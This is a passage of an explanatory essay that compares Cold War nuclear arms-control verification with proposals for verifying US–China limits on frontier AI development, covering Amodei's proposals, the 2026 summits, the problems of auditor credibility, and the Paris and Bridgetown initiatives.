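The order was not the only obstacle. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, watched the talks closely but may not have believed that a deal was possible or desirable. They were building their own bomb, which they tested in 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviews the years from 1944 to 1951 and finds that radical schemes for controlling a dangerous technology can attract broad support,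 though some of it may be weak or cynical. In late 1946 the commission approved the main American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. The vote changed little because the plan needed Soviet consent. In 1948 Moscow offered to bring a ban and a control system into force together, but Western governments still thought the inspections it would accept were too weak.

### Small steps and matched steps

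The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed one way round such deadlocks in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT:

1. A government announces a small concession in advance and describes it as the first of a series.
2. It makes the concession on schedule, without waiting for a bargain, in a form that the rival can check.
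3. It invites the rival to reply with a concession of its own choosing.
4. If the rival does, the next steps are larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government responds firmly but leaves the offer open.

Under GRIT, no single step may weaken the country taking it so much that it could not defend itself. Because the first step carries only a small risk, the states don't have to settle who takes a big risk first.

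Unilateral restraint has a mixed record. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others refrained too, and eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. But negotiators had been working on a ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Washington and Moscow, so it is hard to say how much his announcement contributed. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States continued testing, and he resumed about 18 months later.

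The most impressive case is from 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Together they removed thousands of weapons from service faster than any treaty had. But there was no baseline and there were no inspectors, so when American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, nobody could settle the matter.

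The other way is to write down everything both sides will do and then do it in matched stages. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a good example:

1. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and exchanged lists of how many they had and where.
2. They updated the lists after the treaty took effect in June 1988.
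3. That July and August, each side's inspectors visited the other's declared sites to check the lists.
4. Over three years the two sides destroyed the missiles under observation. Inspectors could make short-notice visits, and each country kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories.

By the INF Treaty's 1991 deadline, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. The baseline inspections took place after both governments had bound themselves to the destruction but before most of it was carried out. The inspectors therefore knew what to count, and neither side had opened its bases in return for a vague promise. Signing first also removed Moscow's 1946 objection that the Americans might collect the information and then decide not to disarm.

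Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with making the INF Treaty possible. The treaty worked well while inspectors were on the ground, but their right to visit expired in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

Matched stages also limit what an honest country can lose. Suppose two rivals agree to pause AI training for six months and one of them cheats from the first day. The honest one loses six months if nobody checks until the end, but only about two weeks if they pause for two weeks at a time and renew only after a check. This works only if each check takes only days. Inspections also can't always be split into small steps, because a secret that an inspector learns on the first visit is lost for good.

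### Washington and Beijing

Amodei's September essay sets out a ladder of agreements that the United States might seek with China. Bans on narrow, dangerous uses of AI come first, joint testing is further up, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is near the top. On the lower rungs, each country would give up little and officials could practise working together, as in Osgood's method. Under a speed limit, each country would have to trust that the other was not secretly using AI to build better AI.

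He combines this with tighter chip controls. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wants Washington to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. He wants these measures so that a slowdown does not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

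The combination makes sense from Washington's perspective, because a country with a secure lead can slow down without losing it. From Beijing's, it looks much like the Baruch Plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until it was satisfied with a control system. Amodei would let the United States keep its advantage in chips while China negotiates from a weaker position.

Chinese officials and state media objected on roughly those grounds. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. It also accused Amodei, in a passage that Alberto quotes, of trying to shut China out of global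 AI governance. Yet Chinese leaders also have fears about AI. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, warned the same weekend that in hostile hands it could threaten political security and critical infrastructure.

These objections are to containment and barely address inspection, so they don't show how Beijing would respond to an offer that left out the chip measures or relaxed them in stages as inspectors gained access.

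Trump rejected a slowdown for the opposite reason, that China might benefit. In September he called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy". Less than two weeks later, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said that the United States was ahead by a year or more and that the side in the lead has no reason to open up its technology. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

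Even so, the September summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about risks and benefits. Amodei welcomed the channel. Before the next summit, held in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI.

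Trump came home with a different tone from two months earlier, when he had refused to slow AI development. He told reporters on 20 November that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". This shift has not yet produced any limits, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody announced what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

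Chip policy moved the other way. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Osgood would not have objected to a country guarding its strength while making small concessions. But the controls may be losing their value in negotiations. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy while it built up its own industry, which he thought was many years behind. If he is wrong about that, the United States will have less to trade each year, as Bush and Conant expected to happen with the bomb.

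### What states could check

Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by whether countries could verify them today and after five years of serious work. They keep the ratings cautious by assuming, for instance, that a country could train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspecting only the biggest sites would not be enough.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious work? | Between the US and China by early December 2026 |
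|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition | Dialogue under way, with an exchange of testing methods expected |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes | None announced |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe | A channel for reporting incidents |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes | None announced |
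| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited | Humans to take part in military decisions |

The closest thing to a limit that Trump and Xi have agreed on concerns weapons, where verification is weakest. Like Gromyko's 1946 proposal, it is a prohibition without inspection. It may still do some good, since neither side gains much by letting machines start a major operation alone, but neither could reliably tell if the other broke it.

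Amodei's speed limit would be a rule on computing in data centres. He warns that dangerous swarms of agents could appear within six to twelve months, and five years of preparation is long by comparison, so engineers would need to start building the tools before governments agree on a limit, or even on whether to have one. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for such work in *Pacing the Frontier*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying them. Unlike Baruch's plan for inspectors, these preparations would not yet require either country to open anything to inspection.

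Governments have sometimes agreed on limits without inspectors. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement, in 1972, capped missile launchers, which each side could count from satellites. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concedes that the SALT treaties did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but argues that they prepared the way for later cuts. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a cap on new data centres, because satellites can see buildings and power lines. Such a cap would be crude, like any limit on computing power alone, and is politically unlikely while Trump is urging American communities to accept more data centres.

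What happens inside a data centre is much harder to see from outside. Harack and colleagues therefore want each country to help the other check it, starting with the chips. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and fit with controls, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

### American auditors and Chinese doubts

METR and the other evaluators now working inside American companies could not do this job for Beijing. METR is American, and it has no access to secret government projects. If Washington took over a training run on national security grounds, Beijing would learn nothing about that run from a favourable report on the company.

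Suppose an American company has promised to keep to a limit, and observers think there is a 50 per cent chance that it is cheating. Suppose also that everyone expects an honest company to get a clean report 95 per cent of the time. Both figures are invented for illustration.

| Who is judging, and what kind of check | Chance that a cheat gets a clean report, in the observer's view | Chance of cheating, in the observer's view, after a clean report |
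|---|---|---|
| A rival American company, American evaluators | 30% | 24% |
| Beijing, American evaluators | 80% | 46% |
| Beijing, inspection in which China takes part | 10% | 10% |

The same report more than halves the American rival's suspicion but barely reduces the Chinese government's. An audit would reassure a hostile state only if it reached AAL-4, the level meant to withstand deliberate deception, and covered all the chips in the country.

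Beijing has less reason to doubt an American evaluator who reports that an American company is moving dangerously fast than one who reports restraint, because the first report embarrasses the company. METR's finding that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed was probably credible in Beijing for this reason. American audits could therefore alarm China more easily than they reassure it, especially if they describe capabilities and include little about restraint.

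The US government has the same problem with Chinese developers. China's answer to the British and American AI safety institutes is a network of existing organisations called the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that, as of June 2025, the network did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. If the association published a reassuring audit of a Chinese developer, American officials would presumably treat it as Chinese officials would treat an audit by METR. Americans can test the many Chinese models whose weights are public, but not those whose weights are private.

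American audits could still serve as one of Osgood's opening steps. The US government could publish the methods and a summary of results, invite China to do the same for its own developers, and offer to let Chinese experts repeat a few of the tests on a released model. These steps would not expose training methods, and they would give the two governments shared terms, which they would need before exchanging lists as was done for missiles.

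### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A country that destroys a missile no longer has it, but a country could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive in a safe. A treaty would therefore have to govern the chips that run models as well as the models themselves. Training is also easier to hide than a missile programme, because a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one that answers customers' questions, and the same chips can do both on the same day.

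In 1946 the American government owned every atomic bomb in the world and could offer to give them up. The leading American AI models belong to private companies, and outside evaluators work there only by invitation. A president who promised China access to those companies would need their consent or a new law. Export controls were enough to withdraw two of Anthropic's models within days, but ordering a company to stop selling is simpler than ordering it to admit Chinese inspectors. Private ownership also has an advantage, because companies can reach agreements across borders without a treaty, and Musk's proposal for peer review includes Chinese developers.

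The public's experience also differs, because by 1946 everyone had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control them. It adds that radical plans become politically possible when a technology is spectacularly disruptive or international politics is in crisis. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed people in the industry but injured nobody.

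### Paris and Bridgetown

Two international initiatives in November 2026 put scrutiny ahead of limits. Signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France launched on 9 November, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. Its first signatories were six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Two weeks later President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

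Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in the signatories' markets. Developers would have an incentive to sign, because those that declined would lose customers. The rule would not need the consent of Washington or Beijing. The principles would first need more precise wording, because a company could claim that outside testing was not "appropriate" for any model it wanted to keep private.

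On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Such an agreement would settle rules and scrutiny together, as the INF Treaty did. Guterres also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

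A year is a short time to negotiate a treaty, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The UN can't force either of the two leading AI powers to accept inspectors, just as it couldn't impose inspections in 1946. It might get further with incident reports. The United States and China have already agreed to alert each other, and other countries could ask for the same warnings without asking anyone to slow down.

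The Bridgetown summit also urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of chips. The purpose is mainly economic, but the investment could also help with verification. Neither the United States nor China is likely to trust the other's evaluators, and few skilled ones work elsewhere today. Evaluators from countries aligned with neither could check both, though they would need training first.
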